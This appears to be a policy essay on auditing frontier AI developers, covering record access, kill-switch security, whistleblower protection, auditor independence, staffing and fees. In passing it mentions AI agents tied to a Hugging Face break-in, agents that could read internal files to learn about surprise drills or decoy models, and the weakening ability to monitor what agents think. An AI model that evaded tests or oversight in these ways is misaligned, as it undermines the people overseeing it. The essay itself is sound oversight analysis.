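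Even clear notice may not be enough. In Horne v. Department of Agriculture (2015), the Court wrote that selling raisins is not a special benefit that the government can trade for a farmer's property. An AI developer could make the same argument about selling access to a model. The developer's case would be weaker if officials only read its records in confidence, because the records would stay secret.

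Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission must state the legal basis and purpose of any request for information and specify what it wants. Officials must protect trade secrets and source code. The Commission must let providers respond before fining them, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel or change the fine.

### What an auditor can prove

Suppose Larkfield's yearly auditor finds that someone approved Kestrel at 9:10, before the safety results arrived at 11:40. Larkfield replies that the auditor confused two time zones. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' FRONTIER Act, the company could have banned the auditor from taking notes or making copies to protect its trade secrets or cybersecurity, so the auditor might have only their memory of the two times as evidence.

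An IVO would be in a better position, because restrictions on it must be "narrowly tailored" and it would have to keep the material supporting its report for five years, which it could hardly do if it were banned from copying.

| Reader | What they could see and keep | What they could prove |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance auditor, FRONTIER Act | The relevant records, possibly without notes or copies | Little, if the company disputes it |
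| IVO, FRONTIER Act | Unredacted records and the material behind its report | Most of its findings |
| Under Secretary and Attorney General, FRONTIER Act | A redacted compliance report; the unredacted IVO report and supporting material on request | Mostly what the auditors kept |
| CISA, Kill Switch Act | Subpoenaed documents and sworn testimony | Findings about shutdown capability and incidents |
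| The public | Redacted reports under the FRONTIER Act; no right to company submissions under the Kill Switch Act | Almost nothing |

The compliance auditor could solve this problem easily by computing the hash of the disputed record and taking away only those 64 characters. If Larkfield later produced a different version in court, the hashes would not match. If it produced nothing, the missing file would itself be a finding. Larkfield should add a long random number to very short records before they are hashed. Without it, anyone who had the hash could also hash the words "approved" and "refused" and see which one matched. The sponsors should give auditors an express right to take hashes, since a company could otherwise prohibit them as note-taking.

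Redaction can also hide a result from the public. The FRONTIER Act would let developers black out details to protect their "risk-prevention mechanisms", which plainly include a shutdown mechanism. Larkfield could therefore remove a failed drill from the public report. Officials who thought a redaction in an IVO report went too far could have the Under Secretary review it within 30 days, but the bill has no such procedure for compliance reports. A better rule would require the company to publish the result but let it hide how the mechanism works. Once Larkfield has fixed the fault, telling the public that a stop took seven minutes instead of five would help an intruder very little.

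Both bills exempt some information from freedom-of-information requests. The FRONTIER Act's exemption covers only IVO reports and their supporting material. For incident reports, a company would have to rely on the general exemption for confidential business information. The exemption in the U.S. House of Representatives' Kill Switch Act covers all nonpublic information that a company submits under the act, and it also overrides state and local disclosure laws. It does not clearly cover CISA's own conclusions, so a journalist might still obtain part of an inspection report.

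### Audits as a target for hackers

Companies have a good security reason to keep their shutdown plans secret. If a regulator collects these plans from every frontier developer, anyone who breaks into its files could learn how to disable the shutdown mechanisms. In January 2024, hackers got into a CISA system that held chemical plants' security plans and assessments of their weaknesses. CISA found no evidence that the hackers had copied the data, but could not rule out that they had seen some of it. The Kill Switch Act would send developers' records to CISA.

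A stop command is an even more attractive target. The CyberScoop opinion piece *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes* argues that mandatory kill switches would endanger critical infrastructure. The U.S. government proposed the Clipper chip in 1993 to encrypt telephone calls, with federal agencies holding copies of the keys. A year later the researcher Matt Blaze found a way to use the encryption while blocking the government's access.

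The Kill Switch Act would not give officials a key or a button, so the comparison is weaker than the title suggests. It applies much better to proposals for remote control of chips. In February 2024, Slashdot reported that researchers who had described chips with renewable licenses also warned that criminals might exploit a badly designed switch.

So a regulator should not have a remote stop command. An official can telephone Larkfield's duty manager, who calls back on a number agreed in advance. That adds a minute or two, which is little compared with the half-hour OpenAI allows for verifying an alert. If lawmakers insist on a remote command, it should require approval from two people. If each official's credentials have a 2% chance of being stolen in a given year, and the thefts are independent, the chance that both are stolen is 0.04%. But officials in one agency often use the same network,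 so the second approval should come from outside that agency.

A live feed is safer if data can travel only outward. A device called a data diode enforces this physically, for example with a light source at one end of a fiber and only a detector at the other. An intruder at the regulator could then read the feed but not send anything back to Larkfield. The feed's counts and hashes would also be worth less to a thief than full transcripts.

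For the most sensitive records, auditors should read the originals on the company's premises and leave the copies there in sealed storage. This requires travel and takes time, and it works only if the auditors can take notes. The company should also log which files each auditor opens, since auditors can steal secrets too. But managers who read that log could see where the investigation was heading and prepare the next witness. An outside custodian could hold the log and release it only after the audit, or earlier if there were signs of theft.

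AI developers also have a security problem that few other companies share, because their own agents may be able to read internal documents. If Larkfield keeps the date of a surprise drill or the list of decoy models in a shared folder, the systems under test could find it. The auditor should therefore keep those plans off any computer that an agent can reach.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

On October 9, 2026, OpenAI publicly defended its dismissal the previous week of three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been its main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that the company told him he was being fired for the way he communicated with METR. It put nothing in writing and didn't specify what he had said. "Talking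 to METR was my job," he added. He believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

Balesni wrote that OpenAI had told him he spoke too much to outside safety groups. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* reports that the researchers said in their letter that he had removed sensitive details before sharing material. Wang warned that the dismissals signaled to remaining staff that they could be next if they raised concerns or worked closely with outsiders.

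OpenAI's research leaders gave a different account in a statement quoted at length in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They wrote that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and referred to a "significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the letter described. They denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns and wrote that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising them. The company declined to discuss the details, which is normal in employment disputes but leaves outsiders unable to check its account.

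Both accounts could be partly true. A policy on sensitive information might prohibit the kind of conversation an investigator needs, and an employee could break it while trying to help. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi observes that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers, but he expects the dismissals to discourage others from speaking whatever the facts were. He is probably right about the deterrent effect, because an engineer deciding whether to answer an auditor's question doesn't know what was in OpenAI's files either.

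Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a reason to pull back from METR. That fear has not fully come true, since OpenAI signed an agreement with METR in November, but the outside groups' access to employees is limited.

### Protecting witnesses

Existing law might not have protected conversations with METR. California's SB 53 bars retaliation against employees responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents if they report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the act. But they have to report it to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, and METR is none of these. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act protects people who confidentially disclose a trade secret to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected crime or other violation, but a private auditor is usually neither.

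CalMatters reported that California plans to extend its witness protections to contractors and former employees. This would help, since contractors often run evaluations and former employees can describe old approvals. Legislators should also add licensed auditors to the list of people a witness may speak to. Otherwise, employees will take a legal risk by answering questions from the auditors the state sends.

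Congress has gone backward on whistleblower protection. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a June draft, had a section that would have protected employees and contractors who reported violations of federal law related to AI, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, the July bill that grew from this draft, has no such section, and neither does the Kill Switch Act. Under the FRONTIER Act, an employee could confidentially report an incident as a member of the public, but the Under Secretary would have to review only developers' reports and could choose whether to read the public's.

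Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that a separate AI Whistleblower Protection Act has been in a House committee since May 2025 without a markup, the session in which members amend a bill and vote on it. Jay Obernolte, who also introduced the FRONTIER Act, sponsors the whistleblower bill, and Ted Lieu, the sponsor of the Kill Switch Act, cosponsors it. Both could have included its protections in their newer bills.

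American financial law already has a workable test for retaliation. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, an employee must show that a protected report contributed to the dismissal. The employer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. In Murray v. UBS (2024), the Supreme Court confirmed that the employee does not have to prove that the employer intended to retaliate. If this test had covered conversations with outside investigators, OpenAI would have had to show its evidence to a judge or official, though not necessarily to the public.

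An AI law should also require written reasons whenever a company dismisses someone who has spoken to an auditor in the past year, with a copy to the regulator. The company could still fire a person who really did sell its secrets, but it couldn't wait until the dispute became public to choose its explanation.

### When officials misuse their powers

A government could also use these powers to punish a company it dislikes. Frazier (2026) warns in an October article, *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, that it remains "dangerously unclear" who would trigger a kill switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, predicts in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) that officials are far more likely to use the bill's powers wrongly than to stop an intrusion with them.

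At 5:21 p.m. on a Friday in June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to cut off every foreign national from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including its own foreign employees. *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) explains that the suspension became worldwide because Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality at scale. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) found the legal authority for the order plausible but the facts unclear.

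The Department of War had separately labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk. According to EFF, a digital rights group, the label followed the company's refusal to let the government use its models to kill people autonomously or spy on Americans. In August, Judge Rita Lin vacated this designation, but another remained in place. She wrote that national security is "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics" (quoted in Lee, Ramsden and Baptista, 2026, *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"*).

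The law on such designations already had two of the safeguards that people now propose for AI. Lawfare explains that the secretary must make written findings and notify Congress, but the company gets no notice and no chance to respond. Those safeguards did not prevent the designation, and it took a court to remove it, so access to a judge deserves the most attention in the two bills.

| Safeguard | FRONTIER Act | Kill Switch Act |
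|---|---|---|
| Written reasons | A preliminary basis at first, a full finding in a final order | No express duty to give the company reasons |
| Chance to respond first | Yes, unless the danger is too urgent | None |
| Review by the department | A hearing on request, with a ruling within 30 days | A petition within 48 hours; the Secretary has five days, and silence means no |
| Review by a court | Only after a final order, with a narrow exception | The company can petition within 60 days of the order |
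| Congress | A copy of the order within three days and a report twice a year | A report after each order, without a deadline |

The FRONTIER Act is more carefully drafted in every respect except judicial review. A provisional order could stop a model for up to 45 days before a judge reviewed the order. If it covered all of Larkfield's models, the company would lose about $111 million in revenue. If the order then lapsed and no final order followed, a court might never rule on whether it was lawful.

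The exception covers claims that "this section, or the structure or authority of the Secretary" violates the Constitution. It might not apply to a company that accused the Secretary of punishing its political speech, because the company would be challenging one order, not the section or the Secretary's authority. Courts are reluctant to read laws as barring constitutional claims, so they might hear the case anyway. But the sponsors should allow retaliation claims from the first day.

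The Kill Switch Act lets a company go to court sooner, but its grounds for an order are looser. One ground is that a model pursued a goal its developer or operator did not intend. Many models do this at some point, so an official looking for a pretext would probably find one. The order must be proportionate, which gives a judge a standard to enforce.

New laws could also reduce the danger. The Cato Institute's *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* points out that the executive can already penalize AI companies without a specific statute or published reasons. It adds that Emil Michael, vice chair of a White House task force on AI, has said the government would probably use export controls again against a company that doesn't "cooperate". The FRONTIER Act's exclusivity clause would help only if officials gave imminent catastrophe as their reason, so they could avoid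 it by citing a different reason.

Inspections are harder to challenge than shutdowns because each inspection looks routine. Tech Policy Press' *Expressive Governance Is a First Amendment Threat Hiding in Plain Sight* describes how officials can use ordinary tools such as contracts and licenses to penalize views they dislike. An AI regulator could do the same by visiting one company every week, demanding thousands of files, or putting a 24-hour hold on each of its restarts.

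The neutral plan that the Supreme Court required in Barlow's case is a good defense against officials singling out critics, which is hard to do if a published formula decides who gets a routine visit. For any extra visit, the regulator should record the reason beforehand and have a second official sign it. It should also publish the number of visits and holds for each company every year, so that a company with three times as many as its competitors can ask a judge why.

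## Who carries out the audits and who pays

Most of the people who could judge whether Larkfield has repaired Heron work for AI companies. A regulator can hire a few of them or leave the work to private auditors, who can pay more but depend on the companies for access. The rules that American governments adopted or proposed in 2026 mostly rely on private auditors.

### Four arrangements

| Who audits | Expertise | Independence | Speed | Legal authority |
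|---|---|---|---|---|
| The regulator's own inspectors | Hard to recruit on government pay, but they see every company and can compare them | Free of the company, exposed to politicians | Hours or days, depending on travel and warrants | Everything the law grants, including subpoenas and penalties |
| Inspectors resident at the company | Detailed knowledge of one company | Daily contact may make them too sympathetic | Minutes | The same |
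| Licensed private auditors chosen by the company | Can pay market salaries and specialize | Weakest, since the company can replace them | Fast if the company cooperates | Access under a contract or law; no power to give orders |
| Private auditors assigned by the state | The same, minus what they forget to pass on at each change | Better, since the company can't drop them | Slow in the first months | The same, with the state behind them |

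Resident inspectors can learn about problems through everyday conversation with staff, which visiting inspectors have little chance to do. An inspector based at OpenAI might have heard about the agents' message board over lunch, weeks before the July outage.

No small group of auditors will have all the skills an audit needs. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, and his colleagues recently wrote guidelines on AI evaluation for policymakers. They recommend using experts in fields from cybersecurity to mental health and examining a company's internal incentives as well as its technology, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). The FRONTIER Act would let an IVO subcontract parts of an assessment, as long as it remained responsible for the whole.

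### Tasks that need an official

A private auditor can do most of the daily work, including comparing clearances with the job scheduler, timing a drill, computing hashes and watching a restart. But only officials can get a warrant, order a halt, impose a fine or compel testimony under oath from an engineer who refuses to talk.

American courts have generally let private bodies help an agency if the agency keeps the final say. In 1940 the Supreme Court upheld a law under which coal producers proposed minimum prices, because a public commission could reject them. By the same logic, a private observer could probably order a short hold on a restart if an official had to confirm the hold within a few hours.

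Under the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, an IVO would have to judge whether a developer had reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, defined as one that the model's expected benefits outweigh. How many deaths a useful product may risk is a political question, but a private firm hired by the developer would be the first to answer it. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security should set the standard by regulation and leave the IVO to measure against it.

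An IVO that discovers an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce as soon as practicable, and within 72 hours. A referral made at the deadline could come too late, since the break-in at Hugging Face began about three days after the agents got back online.

### Licenses and immunity under the FRONTIER Act

To get a license, an IVO would send the Under Secretary a plan describing its methods, its staff's qualifications and its subcontractors. The Under Secretary would have to find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every element of the plan is adequate. Panels of experts could advise on each license.

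The detailed conflict-of-interest rules would come later, in regulations that must cover funding sources and the IVO's checks on its personnel. For the yearly compliance audit, the bill itself bars any financial interest between the developer and the auditor, as well as payment that depends on the result. But each developer would choose its own auditors, and the bill does not stop it from replacing an IVO after a harsh report.

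The start date depends on the supply of auditors. Developers would have to hire an IVO one year after the Under Secretary first licenses one that can take on a client. If the first license took a year, the first engagement might begin two years after enactment, and if nobody qualified, the duty would never begin. The bill would have the Government Accountability Office report on the market every year, so Congress would learn of any shortage.

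The Under Secretary would have to revoke the license of an IVO whose methods had become obsolete or that had lost its independence. An IVO would also lose its license if a model it had verified turned out not to meet the standard, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate repair that the developer failed to make. This would encourage IVOs to be thorough, but also to list every conceivable weakness, which could make a serious one hard to find.

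In return, a licensed IVO would get broad immunity from lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models it had assessed. The only exception covers death or serious injury caused by the IVO's willful misconduct, which the victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. For example, if an attack by Kestrel cost a hospital chain $2 billion but injured nobody, the chain could not sue the IVO, even if the IVO had knowingly written a false report. The bill prohibits false reports but sets no fine for them, so the main sanction would be losing the license, although lying to a federal agency is already a crime.

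There is a good argument for limiting auditors' liability. A single catastrophe could cost more than all the country's AI auditors are worth combined, and few of them could buy insurance without a limit. Congress could instead cap an IVO's liability at a multiple of its fee and remove the cap for deliberate falsehoods. This would keep small auditors in business while still exposing them to financial loss.

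### California's auditors

California has enacted rules on who may audit, although no company has to hire an auditor. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, AB 1405 bars anyone from selling audits of compliance with the state's AI laws without registering, starting in January 2029. Registered auditors may not review their own earlier work or assign anyone who was responsible for the audited subject at the company within the previous 12 months. They must keep their reports and supporting documents for ten years.

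SB 813 adds a voluntary tier of independent verification organizations (IVOs) with proven expertise in AI risk. Companies have some reason to hire an auditor even when they don't have to, because a court may consider an audit in a lawsuit over harm from a model. Governor Newsom's September order moved several deadlines forward. Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* reports that the state must publish its criteria for IVOs by May 1, 2027, and complete key work on the registry by December 1.

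The same order asked experts whether to require frontier companies to house an IVO in their labs for regular audits, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026). The November plan calls for mandatory, ongoing outside oversight (Governor of California), which the state could arrange with or without basing auditors permanently in the labs. The plan also proposes that the state license auditors and revoke the licenses of those that lose their independence or expertise, CalMatters reports. It recommends only that the state consider assigning auditors to companies.

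### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six companies signed on September 29, also relies on private auditors. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers: internal controls, a team that checks them, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives the reports and makes sure problems get fixed. The Accord is voluntary, though Trump called it morally binding.

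Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026, and will aim to have a board committee review their compliance by January 31, 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The White House announced these dates on December 3.

That leaves four weeks to find auditors in a field with few of them. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord sets no single testing method and provides for no common, government-appointed auditor. One company could therefore hire specialists to test its monitoring for months while another hires an accounting firm to review its policies, and both would have met their commitments. If the companies publish their contracts with auditors, those will reveal more than the announcement did. The terms to check are who may end the contract, whether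 the auditor may publish its findings, and whether it can see training as well as released products.

### Who should choose the auditor

Rif Saurous of METR described to California's Senate a "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the labs. METR takes no payment for its reviews, so money cannot fully explain this pressure. Evaluators need access to do their work, and the developer decides who gets it. Jefferson Public Radio reports that Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, has heard the same worry from other evaluators. She asked what they avoid saying to be let back in.

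Bond ratings provide some of the clearest evidence on whether it matters who pays. In the early 1970s, Moody's charged the companies whose bonds it rated, while Standard & Poor's still charged investors. The accounting researchers John Jiang, Mary Stanford and Yuan Xie later compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. Standard & Poor's was stricter until 1974, when it also began charging the companies and the difference disappeared.

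Financial auditing has kept the company as the customer but added safeguards. In 2000 Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. After Enron collapsed, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which banned auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit and had an independent committee of the board hire them. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect the auditors. The board's inspectors still find many weak audits. In 46% of those they reviewed in 2023, and 39% a year later, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence for its opinion. (They partly choose risky audits to review, so the average audit is probably better.)

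In South Korea, listed companies generally choose their own auditor for six years, and then a regulator assigns one for the next three. Businesses have complained about higher fees, and it is hard to tell whether auditors are doing better work or just working more hours.

The best experiment on who pays auditors comes from pollution control in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their emissions. Esther Duflo and three colleagues assigned auditors at random to about half of 473 plants, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had others repeat some of the measurements. Under the old system, auditors had reported that 7% of plants broke the limit on particulates, when the true figure was 59%. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report a violating plant as compliant, and the plants they audited polluted less.

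The experiment changed assignment, payment and rechecking together, so it can't show which mattered most. An AI audit is also harder to repeat than a measurement of smoke. Still, the experiment supports doing all three. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, wants companies and governments to pay evaluators from a common pool, and Anthropic has endorsed the idea. But with a pool alone, the developer would still control access, so the state should also assign the auditor.

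Assigning auditors won't help much until there are more of them. If only three firms can audit a frontier developer, Larkfield will soon get the same one again. In September, more than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter suggesting another remedy, which is to admit several groups at once, with the same access as the company's own safety staff and full control over what they publish. Groups that know they will read each other's reports are less likely to soften their criticism.

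According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), Anthropic's own proposal would let evaluators publish almost anything except confidential information, including concerns about how the developer behaved during the review. That would give evaluators more freedom to publish than METR had when it reviewed Anthropic's research and the company redacted most of the best evidence. Anthropic could still argue about what counts as confidential, though.

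### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

The NRC, America's nuclear regulator, has kept inspectors at power plants since the late 1970s, and normally has at least two at each site. They can enter any part of the plant, read its logs and attend its meetings. The NRC moves them after seven years at most, because inspectors who work beside the same engineers for a decade tend to trust them.

Resident inspectors can still miss problems. The NRC had them at Davis-Besse during the years when acid was eating through the reactor's lid. They saw the plant every day, but people rarely entered the area around the lid, and the company's reports didn't make the danger obvious. AI developers also have activity that people rarely look at, such as the evaluation runs that OpenAI left unmonitored in July.

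AI inspectors should change posts much sooner than nuclear inspectors do. A seven-year posting would cover most of the history of large language models, and a resident inspector who stays for 18 months will already have seen several generations of Heron. The regulator should also have a second team, based elsewhere, repeat some of the resident inspectors' checks.

### The staff that governments have now

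In the United States, the obvious source of expertise is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Commerce Department that tests AI models under voluntary agreements. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, puts CAISI's funding for fiscal 2026 at about $15 million, made up of $10 million from Congress and half of a two-year loan. A request for 2027 would raise this to $27 million. The institute estimates that CAISI would need $84 million a year to do everything the administration has asked of it.

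By the same estimate, a technical employee costs CAISI roughly $350,000 a year, including benefits and support. The institute adds 10% for overhead, then 10% of the new total for contracts and 8% of it for computing. At these rates, $15 million pays for about 33 people.

| Body | Money | Staff | Power over frontier developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, United States | About $15 million in fiscal 2026 | Enough money for about 33 | None; voluntary agreements |
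| CISA, United States | Nearly $3 billion in fiscal 2025 | About 2,400 in early 2026, down from 3,400 a year before | None specific to AI; it would enforce the Kill Switch Act |
| AI Security Institute, United Kingdom | About £66 million a year | More than three times CAISI's | None; voluntary access |
| AI Office, European Union | About €46 million at its launch in 2024 | More than 125 in 2025 | Information requests, model evaluations and fines, through the Commission |

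CISA is by far the largest, but it defends government networks and critical infrastructure, and few of its staff have examined an AI developer. The EU's AI Office has the strongest powers, but it also has to fund research and promote AI, so only part of its staff supervises models. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* compared Britain with the United States and found that the latest safety documents from OpenAI and Anthropic listed several weaknesses discovered by the British institute and none discovered by CAISI.

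Congress may slightly increase CAISI's funding. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that a pending bill would provide $20 million a year. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, believes the center needs about $100 million.

Money would not protect CAISI from political pressure. In April, the White House removed the center's newly chosen leader, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. By June there were reports that officials had told the center to stop publishing its test results, and the Office of Senator Budd (2026) wrote to the White House to ask about them. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) reported that in November the center, by then renamed to include "Super Intelligence", still had no permanent leader. Its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House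 office (PBS News' *AP sources* (2026)).

A public inspector is not automatically more independent than a private one. An inspector who fears the White House may be too easy on a favored company or too hard on one that has fallen out with the president. A regulator whose members serve fixed terms, like the NRC's commissioners, would be better protected, though recent presidents' attempts to dismiss such officials have weakened that protection. Private auditors who are allowed to publish their findings are a useful check on officials as well as on companies.

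### How many inspectors?

Suppose a national regulator supervises eight developers and uses only its own inspectors. All the numbers in the table below are assumptions.

| Task | Work at one developer in a year | Person-days |
|---|---|---|
| Records | Six people for 20 days | 120 |
| Sites | Three sites, at 15 person-days each | 45 |
| Drills | Four, each taking three people four days | 48 |
| Restarts | Two, each with one inspector on watch at all hours for 20 days, plus 10 person-days of preparation and reporting | 140 |
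| Total | | 353 |

Auditing eight developers takes 2,824 person-days. The regulator also needs someone at a central desk at all hours to follow the live feeds and answer calls. Covering that post takes 168 hours a week, or 4.2 people working 40-hour weeks, before allowing for leave. If each inspector works 180 eight-hour shifts a year after holidays, leave, training and travel, it takes 6.1 people.

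The desk adds 1,095 shifts, for a total of 3,919. At 180 shifts per inspector, that takes 21.8 inspectors. With one lawyer, manager or other support worker for every two inspectors, the regulator needs about 33 people. At the Institute for Progress's rates, they would cost about $15 million a year, the same as CAISI's whole budget. The regulator would need this money on top of what CAISI already spends on testing models.

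The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Inspectors | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.8 | |
| Six sites per developer instead of three | 23.8 | 2.0 |
| Eight drills instead of four | 23.9 | 2.1 |
| Twice as many days on records | 27.1 | 5.3 |
| Four restarts instead of two | 28.0 | 6.2 |
| Sixteen developers instead of eight | 37.5 | 15.7 |
| A round-the-clock post at every developer instead of one central desk | 64.4 | 42.6 |

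Keeping inspectors at every developer around the clock would affect the total most, nearly tripling the number of inspectors and raising the cost to about $44 million. On most nights the extra inspectors would have nothing to do. The money would be better spent on a central desk that can send someone within hours. Resident inspectors who work ordinary hours are a cheaper compromise, at roughly 1.4 people for each weekday post.

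The number of restarts is the least certain assumption. OpenAI alone had at least four in 2026, counting its long-running model, the July evaluations and the two pauses in training. After the Hugging Face incident, it also assessed workloads one by one before they resumed. If each workload counted as a restart, and every developer had 50 restarts a year, watching them would take 156 inspectors. Lawmakers therefore need to define a restart narrowly enough that the regulator can attend the serious ones.

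Using private auditors would reduce the regulator's staff less than one might expect. If they took over the work on records, sites and drills, and officials repeated a tenth of it, the regulator would still need about 13 inspectors, because most of the remaining time goes into restarts and the desk. A stronger reason to use private auditors is that they can hire specialists the government can't.

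### Taxes, company fees and a charge on audits

Funding the regulator from general taxes keeps its income independent of the companies it inspects. But Congress decides the amount every year, and it gave CAISI the same $10 million three years in a row while AI models improved greatly. A regulator that depends on yearly budgets may also have to send its inspectors home during a government shutdown.

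The NRC gets nearly all of its budget from the companies it regulates, as the law requires. It charges them a little over $300 an hour for inspections and reviews, plus roughly $5 million a year for each power reactor. Split equally among the eight developers, the $15 million would come to about $1.9 million each, which is 0.2% of Larkfield's yearly revenue from its models.

With hourly fees, a company would pay extra for reporting an incident. At the staffing estimate's rates, an inspector's day costs about $3,800, so Larkfield would pay about $265,000 each time it reported an incident and an inspector watched the restart. That is small compared with the cost of the halt itself, but there is no reason to charge companies for being honest, and a flat yearly fee avoids doing so.

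In 2025 the accounting oversight board had a budget of about $400 million, most of which came from a levy on public companies in proportion to their market value. An AI regulator could instead divide its costs among developers in proportion to their spending on computing, since many developers are not publicly traded. The FRONTIER Act would charge large developers a fee that covers only the cost of registering them, though a one-sentence amendment could extend it to inspections.

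California's experts proposed a surcharge on what AI companies pay their auditors. According to CalMatters, the money would go to CalCompute, a public computing project, rather than to audits. A surcharge would be an unreliable way to fund a regulator. To raise $15 million from a 10% charge, the eight developers would have to spend $150 million on audits, or almost $19 million each. A company that bought a less thorough audit would also pay a smaller surcharge, even though the regulator would have more reason to check it.

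The best combination is a flat fee on developers to fund the regulator's routine work, a separate pool of money from the same companies to pay assigned auditors, and some tax money in reserve for emergencies. Congress should still approve the total so that the regulator can't raise its own fees.

### Recruiting people, and keeping them independent

The government's main difficulty in hiring is pay. The Institute for Progress based its estimate on a salary of $195,200, near the top of the ordinary federal scale, but experienced researchers at frontier companies can earn several times as much. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) reports that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector. Special hiring rules allow higher salaries for some senior scientists, and a regulator would need to use those rules freely.

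Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, favors "tours of duty", in which experts join the government for a limited time. This would bring in people who know how current training runs work, but many inspectors would expect their next job offer to come from a company they were inspecting.

A long ban on inspectors taking jobs at AI companies would deter recruits. A reasonable limit would let former inspectors join any AI company except those they had inspected in the previous year. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act has a similar one-year rule for auditors who take senior financial jobs at a client. Recruits who come from a developer should sell their shares in it before they start and not inspect it for at least a year. Because they know its weak points, they should brief the team that inspects it.

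Some inspectors will need security clearances, because developers test whether their models can help with weapons and cyberattacks. A clearance can take many months, so the regulator should apply before the law takes effect. Otherwise, its inspectors won't be able to open many of the files. The regulator should also get a few private auditors cleared in advance.

Budgets fall short on computing more often than on any other need. The estimate above leaves about $1 million a year for it, enough for two and a half investigations like METR's of the July incident, which used roughly $400,000 in computing credits. Developers should therefore have to provide computing for audits, on machines where the auditor controls what runs and the company can't see the tests in advance.
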